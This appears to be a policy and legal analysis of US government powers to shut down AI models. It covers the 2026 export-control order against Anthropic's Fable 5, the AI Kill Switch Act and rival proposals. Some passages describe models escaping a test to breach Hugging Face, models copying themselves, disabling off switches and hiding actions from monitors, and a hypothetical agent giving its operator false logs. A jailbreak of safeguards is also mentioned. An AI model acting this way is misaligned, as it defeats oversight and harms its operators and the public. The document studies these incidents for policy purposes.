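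Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), writing that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration it had reviewed were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the code that exploited one of them.

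More than 80 outside cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said the researchers had asked only the kind of questions that defenders ask every day.

Anthropic ran these comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but they are a good answer to the specific finding, because if cheaper models can do the same thing, taking Fable 5 offline doesn't protect anyone from that ability. The comparisons are a weaker answer to the government's broader worry. Officials thought the underlying model was more dangerous than anything else on the market, and Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using its full hacking ability. A gap in those safeguards might mean there were others. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a jailbreak that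 unlocked a wide range of hacking skills, and that no developer can yet prevent every minor jailbreak. A rule that allowed no jailbreaks would keep every powerful model off the market.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, defended the order before a House committee. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, researchers at that center tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim of an emergency, although the center may have reached it only after the order.

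In both accounts, Anthropic refused officials' request to withdraw the models and kept them online. But it argued that there was no serious danger, and nobody independent could decide who was right.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington over the following days. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. It also let Anthropic's own foreign employees use the model again. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed offline because it was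 meant for the general public.

On June 30, after 18 days, Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the settlement still causes users a small inconvenience.

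The settlement is conditional. Lutnick wrote that the department could bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The full terms of Anthropic's commitments are not public.

### How a private letter can impose a license requirement

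Export rules normally work through public lists of controlled goods and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act faster by privately notifying one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The requirement applies at once, without public comment.

BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the tool familiar but this order unprecedented in breadth, because it covered every foreign national. Kessler told the House committee that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export license applications, do not have to approve these letters.

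Lutnick cited two legal provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations** lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

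The first provision is the basis for the letter procedure, but it applies to a short list of countries, so it does not obviously justify a ban that covered Britain, Canada and Japan. Commerce could reply that a spy agency can easily open an account through a friendly country, but that would not explain why the ban had to cover Anthropic's own Canadian engineers.

The second provision has no list of countries, but the same section requires interagency and public notice steps before the department treats something as an emerging technology. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed those steps, in a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026). One of the four was Ted Lieu, who introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later. Kessler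 later answered that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, but that answer covers the first provision better than the second.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

The larger legal question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything, since a foreign user of a hosted model receives only its answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, considered three things the government might be trying to control: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

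Model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but a control on them would apply mainly to Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

The argument about answers is more promising for the government. Export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled. If Fable 5 explained to a foreign user how to build one of those tools, that answer might be an export, though most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with hacking. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Lutnick's letter targeted the models rather than any kind of answer, and named no controlled item that the answers would help anyone build.

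Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Whether the rule covers access to a model depends on whether letting someone use the model "releases" it. BIS explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. It also told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

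The government's best reply is that people can copy part of Fable 5's ability without seeing its weights, by training a new model on its answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing it. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that people can hardly read. An expert can sometimes work backward from object code to the source, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. If sharing object code is not a release of the source, it is hard to see why giving someone access to a chatbot would be a release of the model.

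In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology remotely. Critics of the letter take the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. But an unfinished bill is weak evidence of what existing law means, since Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

On balance, the legal basis for the ban looks weak for ordinary users and stronger for employees who handle the weights. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access, according to Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models*. If he is right, Anthropic cut off millions of people without being legally required to. But the company had to decide that evening, under threat of prosecution, while preparing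 to sell shares to the public.

### The customer who sued

Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23. Legion, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have hurt the company even if Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as quoted in The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

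Legion asked the judge to strike down the order and said it would also seek a temporary block on enforcement. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under export law, which was probably the right argument to lead with. Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger usually has to show that officials acted outside their authority or violated the Constitution.

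The government lifted the controls a week after Legion filed. No ruling in the case is publicly known, and the government could argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could answer, as the challengers did in the Campbell power plant case, that the dispute may recur and end before a court can rule on it. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement, which would help that argument. The Campbell challengers had to wait 62 days before they could file, more than three times as long as the AI shutdown lasted.

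### Other powers officials might try

The wartime power in Section 706 covers any "facility or station for wire communication". The Communications Act defines wire communication to include equipment and services "incidental to" transmission, so a government lawyer might argue that the power covers a data center. That argument is weak, because a data center running a model is mainly computing rather than passing on messages. The President would have a stronger legal case for closing the cables that serve the data center. That would cut off the model's users, along with every other business in the building, but the model could keep running inside. The power also might not be available in an AI emergency, which might not involve a war.

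The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the President block dealings with foreign people and countries after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It is suited to cases where a hostile government is using an American model. The Treasury Department already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. The law fits poorly when the threat is the model itself, running in Virginia for American customers.

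IEEPA also has an exception that bars the President from restricting "informational materials", such as books and films. Legion argued that Fable 5 and its answers fall under a protection of this kind. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the exception as a serious obstacle to using IEEPA against AI models. But the Treasury Department's rules protect material that already exists, and a chatbot writes its answer only after someone asks. A court could therefore decide that the exception covers a finished report but not a service that writes reports to order.

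The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to put defense orders first, and lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Officials could use it to demand computing power for urgent government work, which might take some chips away from a commercial model. They might also argue that the power to allocate a data center includes the power to keep a dangerous model out of it. But Congress wrote the law to boost production and deal with shortages, so a court would probably ask what the government was trying to produce. Most of the act also expires unless Congress renews it.

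Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act does not clearly allow the government to cut off a data center's electricity, since it deals only with supplying power. Section 215A is a better fit if an AI system is attacking the grid. The President could declare a grid security emergency, and the Secretary of Energy could then order load shedding that included the data center. The order would have to protect or restore the grid, so the Secretary could not use it against an AI system that was attacking banks. Cutting the power also might not stop the model, because large data centers have backup generators and a developer may run the same model in several of them.

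### Does Congress need to pass a new law?

The government can already shut down a hosted model run by an American company in practice, and doing so took one letter and no judge. Sometimes a request is enough. In late June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to approved partners because the government asked it to. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal". By September Lutnick was saying that the government trusted Anthropic because "they've done what we asked", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

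This power has few rules. On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the Fable order amounted to the regime the President had just ruled out, with even less process. In a June 18 letter, the four House members asked what evidence the department had, who could restore access and what criteria Anthropic had to meet. A shutdown statute would normally settle those questions in advance.

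Export law also leaves a large gap, because it controls who may receive a technology but does not stop a company from running a model for Americans. Lutnick's letter took Fable 5 offline in the United States only because Anthropic could not check nationality. A developer that builds such checks could comply with the next letter without shutting its model down. An export order would also have done little against the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, because OpenAI was running them in its own tests, with no foreign customers to cut off.

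The June episode is therefore better evidence for limiting the existing power than for giving officials more. The case for a new power depends on emergencies that export law does not cover, such as a system that is dangerous no matter who uses it. Anthropic supports a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Someone who opposes any shutdown power could reasonably prefer to wait for a court to reject the export theory, since a new statute would give shutdowns a much stronger legal basis.

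If Congress passed a new shutdown law, officials who found its procedure too slow could still write to the company under export law, unless Congress also barred them from using export letters to shut down hosted models. The 2010 cybersecurity bill had the same weakness.

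## What do the proposed AI shutdown laws say?

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down an AI system without going to court first. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would make the Commerce Department persuade a judge before it could block a model. Other US proposals leave shutdowns to developers or rely on regular inspections. A European Union law already lets regulators take a model off the market.

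### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act covers

The bill would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that helps protect computer networks and essential services.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a system is covered if developing it took more than $100 million worth of computing power, at current US cloud prices. A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

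- It runs such a system, or a product that includes one.
- It offers the system to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill could cover a company that is not the developer, such as a software firm that built a popular product on another company's model, if the product earned enough. It would not cover a new developer with a very powerful model and few paying customers. It also exempts anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

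These figures could change, because CISA would have to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. It would consider the cost to small businesses, the need to cover companies whose work could advance AI abilities in areas such as hacking and weapons, and how developers make their model weights available. The first definition appears to leave out developers that only publish open weights, because they do not offer access through an API or hosted service, but a later rule could include them.

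Who the price test covers could also change without any new rule. If cloud prices halved, computing that had cost $150 million would cost $75 million, and a system developed with it might no longer qualify.

### What companies would have to build and report

CISA would have to issue a second set of rules within 90 days, requiring covered companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Companies would have to be able to suspend accounts that the government identifies as well as those they identify themselves. Grounds for suspension could be the risk of a covered incident, a violation of the law, or a violation of the company's own terms of service. The bill does not explain how shutting a system down differs from stopping its inference.

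When writing these rules, CISA would have to consider requiring a graduated response to a credible risk, but it could decide not to require one. The mildest steps are slowing the system or giving it less computing power. A company could also disable one dangerous ability, or move operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to take into account that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. It would also publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

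A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident to DHS, counted from when it becomes aware of the incident.

### The emergency order

The Secretary could issue an order after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". The bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
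- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

An employee who disabled the off switch could cause an incident of the first kind, because that kind is not limited to sabotage by the AI. The bill's examples of the fourth kind include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission or gets hold of its own weights. Only the second kind requires deaths or financial losses.

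Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US spy agencies. Neither would have to agree, and the President would have no formal role. The order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. It could require a company to use any of the four abilities it has to maintain, from suspending a few accounts to taking the whole system offline.

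As soon as practicable, the company would then have to preserve the model weights and the system's telemetry (the data it records about its own operation), tell operators and users as far as practicable about the order and how it might affect them, and confirm to DHS that it had carried out the order. DHS would check this through an audit, an on-site inspection or another kind of forensic review. The Secretary would also send Congress a report naming the company, the actions ordered and the finding behind them.

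A company that objects would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company would also have 60 days from the order's issue to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. The Federal Power Act made the Campbell challengers seek a rehearing before going to court, but this bill does not expressly require a company to go to the agency first. The bill gives customers who lose service no appeal.

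A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for violating the bill's ordinary requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. DHS would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine, but not before issuing the order. At the higher rate, a company with just enough revenue from the system to be covered would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. By comparison, a company can be fined at most $5,000 for disobeying a Section 706 order.

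DHS could subpoena documents and testimony, and could ask the Attorney General to sue over a past or imminent violation. A company would face no penalty for a trivial violation or technical defect that it fixed within 30 days of discovering it.

### What the bill leaves out

The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so an AI system could stay offline until the Secretary chose to lift the order. By contrast, a grid security order under Section 215A lapses after 15 days unless the President makes a new finding. A company can petition the Secretary only within 48 hours, so one that needed three weeks to fix its system would have no set procedure for asking permission to restart it.

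The Secretary has to "determine" that an incident occurred, but the bill does not specify how strong the evidence must be or require the Secretary to show it to the company.

The bill provides no compensation for the company or its customers. It also does not protect the company from lawsuits by customers who lost service because it obeyed. California's law on cutting off phone service gave phone companies that protection.

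The bill sets no deadline for the report to Congress. The Secretary must report "upon an order", which suggests promptness, but a report months later would not clearly break the law. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish the report. It also exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from federal and state open records laws, so a request for them, like EPIC's request for SOP 303, would probably fail.

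### Where the bill stands, and what the Senate has considered

Supporters of the bill include Mark Beall, president of the advocacy group AI Policy Network. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Beall compared the bill to brakes, which let people drive faster, and argued that developers who can shut down their agents would win customers from those who cannot.

H.R. 9917 had not left committee by late November. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, it will lapse, and Lieu will have to introduce it again. No senator is known to have introduced a matching bill.

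The closest Senate proposal is the AI Emergency Button Act from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide whether to use it. The bill would not give the government power to order a shutdown.

On September 16, 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

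Three senior senators were also negotiating a broader bill: Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their plan would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

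Semafor described this as the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. But senators in both parties expected that month that no AI bill would move. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, Anthropic published a policy framework asking Congress to let the government block or delay dangerous models, shortly before the government forced Anthropic's own models offline, according to Quartz (2026). The company later turned those ideas into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published the draft on October 16.

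The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

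The two bills would therefore treat the same event differently. If a model had escaped its developer's control but hurt nobody, DHS could issue an order under the AI Kill Switch Act because the incident had already happened. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to convince a judge that a disaster was about to follow.

The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge might well consider that harm anyway, since the department would have to prove the danger to win.

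Under the draft, no agency or official outside the Commerce Department could suspend a model. This looks like a response to the June shutdown, although Commerce sent the letter that caused it. The draft would also override state laws on AI disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim writes that it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably become harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

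Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He added that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, still thought it a bad sign that Anthropic had offered such weak terms as a starting point.

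### The FRONTIER Act

Critics of Anthropic's draft mostly compared it with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced that bill on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

Much of the bill deals with supervision before an emergency. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor each year to check that they follow it. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also need an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report at least every six months. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register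 with the department but not need a license.

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control or the theft of model weights. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Both deadlines are shorter than the 15 days in the AI Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that developers use only internally, and large developers would normally report on the risks of such use every three months.

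The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction to enforce these transparency and reporting rules. A large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, so a court could order a developer without one to stop operating its model. The order would be based on the missing statement rather than a finding that the model was dangerous.

### Powers in Europe

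Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. General-purpose models, such as those behind the leading chatbots, can do many different tasks. For AI systems, the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system that customers already use.

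The Commission may make such a request where it is "necessary and appropriate". The law calls it a request, but a provider that ignores it can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the provider and make any promises the provider offers legally binding. The provider normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but the Commission can skip this step in urgent cases. Under the Act's original timetable, these enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

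A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill dealt with shutting down data centers rather than models. Such a power could stop an open-weight model running in a data center, along with every other customer's work there.

### The proposals compared

The FRONTIER Act column covers only the enforcement of its transparency and reporting rules.

| Part | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
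|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | Imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from listed causes | A violation of the rules | "Necessary and appropriate" |
| Decision-maker | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting two other officials | A federal court, at Commerce's request | A court, at the request of the Attorney General or a participating state's attorney general | European Commission |
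| Permitted actions | Any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown | Blocking a model's release or use | Injunction to secure compliance; fines of up to $1 million a day for most violations | Restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Process for those affected | 48 hours to petition, an answer within five days, then or instead the D.C. Circuit | Court decision before any block | Court case before any injunction | Normally at least 10 working days to respond first |
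| Duration | No limit | No limit reported | No limit set in the rules | No fixed limit |
| Cost | No compensation | Court weighs the harm of an order; no compensation reported | No compensation in the rules | No compensation |
| Outside oversight | Report to Congress, with no deadline | The court that hears the petition | Published audit summaries; yearly report to Congress and the President from 2028 | EU courts |

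## What should trigger a shutdown order, and who should decide?

A shutdown law can let officials act after an AI system has done harm, when harm is about to happen, or as soon as someone finds a dangerous ability or a broken safeguard. The longer officials have to wait, the better their evidence will be, but the less harm they can prevent.

After the June 2026 shutdown, Rozenshtein argued that the US government had enormous power over the most advanced models but no coherent rules on when or by what standard to use it (as reported in Small Wars Journal, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules*, 2026). The bills that followed have not settled these questions. In October, Klaassen and Frazier argued in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it was still "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified.

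### Three possible triggers

Harm that has already happened is the easiest trigger to check, because officials can count deaths and, more slowly, estimate losses. One part of the AI Kill Switch Act requires at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. This kind of trigger comes too late for disasters that do most of their damage at once. If an AI system had helped someone release a pathogen, shutting it down the next day would not stop the disease. The trigger can also be met after the danger has passed. If a faulty update caused $100 million in losses on Monday and the developer fixed it on Tuesday, a shutdown on Friday would hurt customers without protecting anyone.

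A trigger based on imminent harm lets officials act before anyone is hurt. Anthropic's draft bill uses one, and so does Section 215A, though only for a closed list of threats to the grid. This kind of trigger misses dangers whose timing nobody can predict. Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators would test models and report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But an evaluator who finds that a model can attack a power grid usually cannot tell whether anyone will use it that way next week. A false alarm, such as a planned attack that the attackers had already abandoned, can also set off an imminence trigger.

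Officials can act earliest if a dangerous ability or a failed safeguard is enough to trigger an order. The June 2026 directive came close to this, since officials were worried about what Fable 5 could do and about a way around its safeguards. This trigger misses harm from models with ordinary abilities in sensitive jobs, such as one that controls drug pumps in a hospital. It also covers useful models, because the ability to find software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers.

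The AI Kill Switch Act mixes these designs, since only one of its four kinds of covered incident has to hurt anyone.

### Would the bill have reached the July 2026 breach?

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach and the damage was modest, so to order a shutdown under the U.S. House of Representatives text, DHS would have had to treat the breach as a loss of control. The models did pursue a goal OpenAI had not intended, since OpenAI wanted them to show their hacking skill but not to steal the answers from another company.

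The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is the main obstacle. The sponsors would probably argue that the test ended when the models escaped. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, and Hugging Face's live servers were neither controlled nor simulated. *AI models are escaping their cages*, an August article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, used the breach to argue for the bill and pointed out that the same acts would be a felony if a human committed them.

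However, O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece for CyberScoop, objected that the exclusion exempts the very events that prompted lawmakers to act. The wording gives this reading some support, because only red-teaming has to happen in a controlled environment and the bill never defines "other structured testing". A company could therefore argue that a badly contained test was still a test. Congress could settle the question by ending the exclusion once a system acts outside its test environment.

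The bill's definition of a covered company may also exclude new and unreleased models. To be covered, a company must offer "such technology" to others and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DW described GPT-5.6 Sol as a pre-release model at the time of the breach, and OpenAI never meant to release the other model. If "such technology" means one particular model, the bill would not have covered OpenAI for either one. On that reading, it would also fail to cover nearly every new model in its first year, because a model launched in 2026 earned nothing in 2025.

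The sponsors would probably answer that OpenAI qualifies because of the products it already sells, and that DHS could then give it orders about any of its large systems. This is the better reading, since the bill's list of incidents does not require the system involved to be on sale. A lawyer quoted in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* similarly thought the bill was aimed at the leading developers and the first companies to build on their models. So OpenAI was probably covered, but the testing exclusion leaves real doubt about whether the incident was.

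### Harder cases

Suppose criminals jailbreak a chatbot and use it to break into banks. If the losses reach $100 million, DHS could treat this as harmful conduct that the developer did not intend. Below that figure, DHS would have to call it a loss of control. The developer did not intend the criminals' goal, but it also did not intend the goal of a teenager who tricks the chatbot into writing a rude poem. The bill's examples of lost control all involve a system that breaks its limits by itself, so the sensible reading excludes both cases. DHS would then have to wait for severe damage before it could order a shutdown.

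The sponsors cited the June shutdown as a reason for their bill, but the Fable 5 jailbreak probably would not have triggered a shutdown order under the bill, because accounts of that week mention no attack that used the jailbreak.

**Stolen weights.** A foreign spy agency copying a developer's model weights would not be a covered incident. The bill covers a system that gets hold of its own weights without permission, but it does not mention theft by people. Shutting down the developer's copy would not stop the stolen one anyway.

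An AI tool that gave doctors the wrong doses could cause nine deaths and $99 million in losses and still stay just under both of the bill's limits. If the tool was doing its assigned job badly, none of the bill's other incident categories would apply, and DHS would have to wait for a tenth death or further losses. The bill does not specify whether to add up deaths at different hospitals. It also does not count injuries, while Anthropic's draft would count serious ones. Any numerical limit will exclude some cases just below it, but a law could also cover smaller harm that is likely to continue.

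In the Brown University white paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented servers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false logs so that the firm notices nothing. This would be a covered incident if the underlying model were large enough. But the firm probably earns far less than $500 million from the system, so DHS could not order the firm to stop it. An order to the original developer would not help, because the developer has no control over the adapted agent.

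Open-weight models are also mostly outside the bill. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a CNBC report on an August interview, Lieu confirmed that the current text would not affect them but left open adding them to an "alert system" later.

### Does "has occurred" prevent early action?

Supporters often describe the power as if DHS could use it to prevent harm. Lieu told CNBC that the government must be able to shut down a finished model that "might have" a catastrophic risk. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, an advocacy group's endorsement, MacKenzie wrote of federal authority to require a shutdown "in the face of catastrophic risks". Politico reported that the bill would apply to models the government considers too dangerous.

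The text is narrower because it requires the Secretary to determine that a covered incident "has occurred". Another clause of the bill lets the Attorney General sue over a violation that has occurred, is occurring or "is about to occur". A court would probably infer from this difference that Congress chose not to cover future events in the emergency power.

This matters less than it appears, because some covered incidents are warning signs. Semafor reported that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. Any of these could justify a shutdown order if it happened outside a test, even if nobody had been hurt.

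The bill's warning signs are also very broad. Concealing an action is enough, so a coding agent that hid a failed software check from a monitoring tool would qualify. Because the order would have to be proportionate, DHS could hardly shut down the whole model over one hidden error, but it could still intervene in an ordinary software problem.

DHS could not act before an incident, even if an evaluator found that a model can help design a biological weapon or a spy agency learned that terrorists planned to use the model. Companies would have to maintain controls, such as the ability to suspend a risky account, but they would not have to use them, and the bill gives DHS no clear power to order them to do so before an incident.

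Congress could add the words "or is about to occur", preferably with a requirement to identify the expected harm and explain why the shutdown cannot wait. In the Campbell case, the court required a similar explanation from the Energy Department.

### Would officials know in time?

Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident. OpenAI traced the July attack to its own models on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4. OpenAI shut down the last related version of its prototype on July 29, six days before that deadline.

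DHS could learn of an incident from a victim, an employee or another agency without waiting for the company's report, and it could subpoena records. In July, however, only OpenAI could have quickly traced the attack to its models, because the victim did not know whose they were.

The AI Kill Switch Act could borrow the FRONTIER Act's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent incidents. A company can give a short warning first and explain the cause later, since investigators may need two weeks to write an accurate report.

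Even a 24-hour warning is slow compared with a company's own controls, and officials will rarely act faster than those controls. According to Alex Goryachev, OpenAI told members of Congress in September that the people watching its agents get 30 minutes to check whether a safety alert is real. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company is also working on "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

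A government order is therefore most useful when a company knows about the danger and does not act. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND told Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch because shutting down a system costs them money and helps their competitors. A law could let DHS issue an order only if the company has refused to act, cannot act or has run out of time, but the bill has no such condition.

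### How sure do officials need to be?

Officials will often have to decide before they know whether a danger is real. One way to think about the choice is to compare the expected benefit of an order with its cost. An order is justified when

*probability that the danger is real × harm the order would avert > cost of the order.*

Dividing the cost by the harm averted gives the lowest probability that would justify the order.

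In a hypothetical case with invented figures, thousands of businesses use a company's AI agents. An alert suggests that the agents have been creating hidden logins at banks, but the alert could be a software error. If the danger is real, it would cause $3 billion in harm. Slowing the agents down would cost $5 million and avert 40 percent of that harm. Taking them offline for three days would cost $600 million and avert 90 percent. The last row of the table assumes a catastrophe 100 times as large.

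| Order | Cost | Harm averted if the danger is real | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the agents down | $5 million | $1.2 billion | 0.4% |
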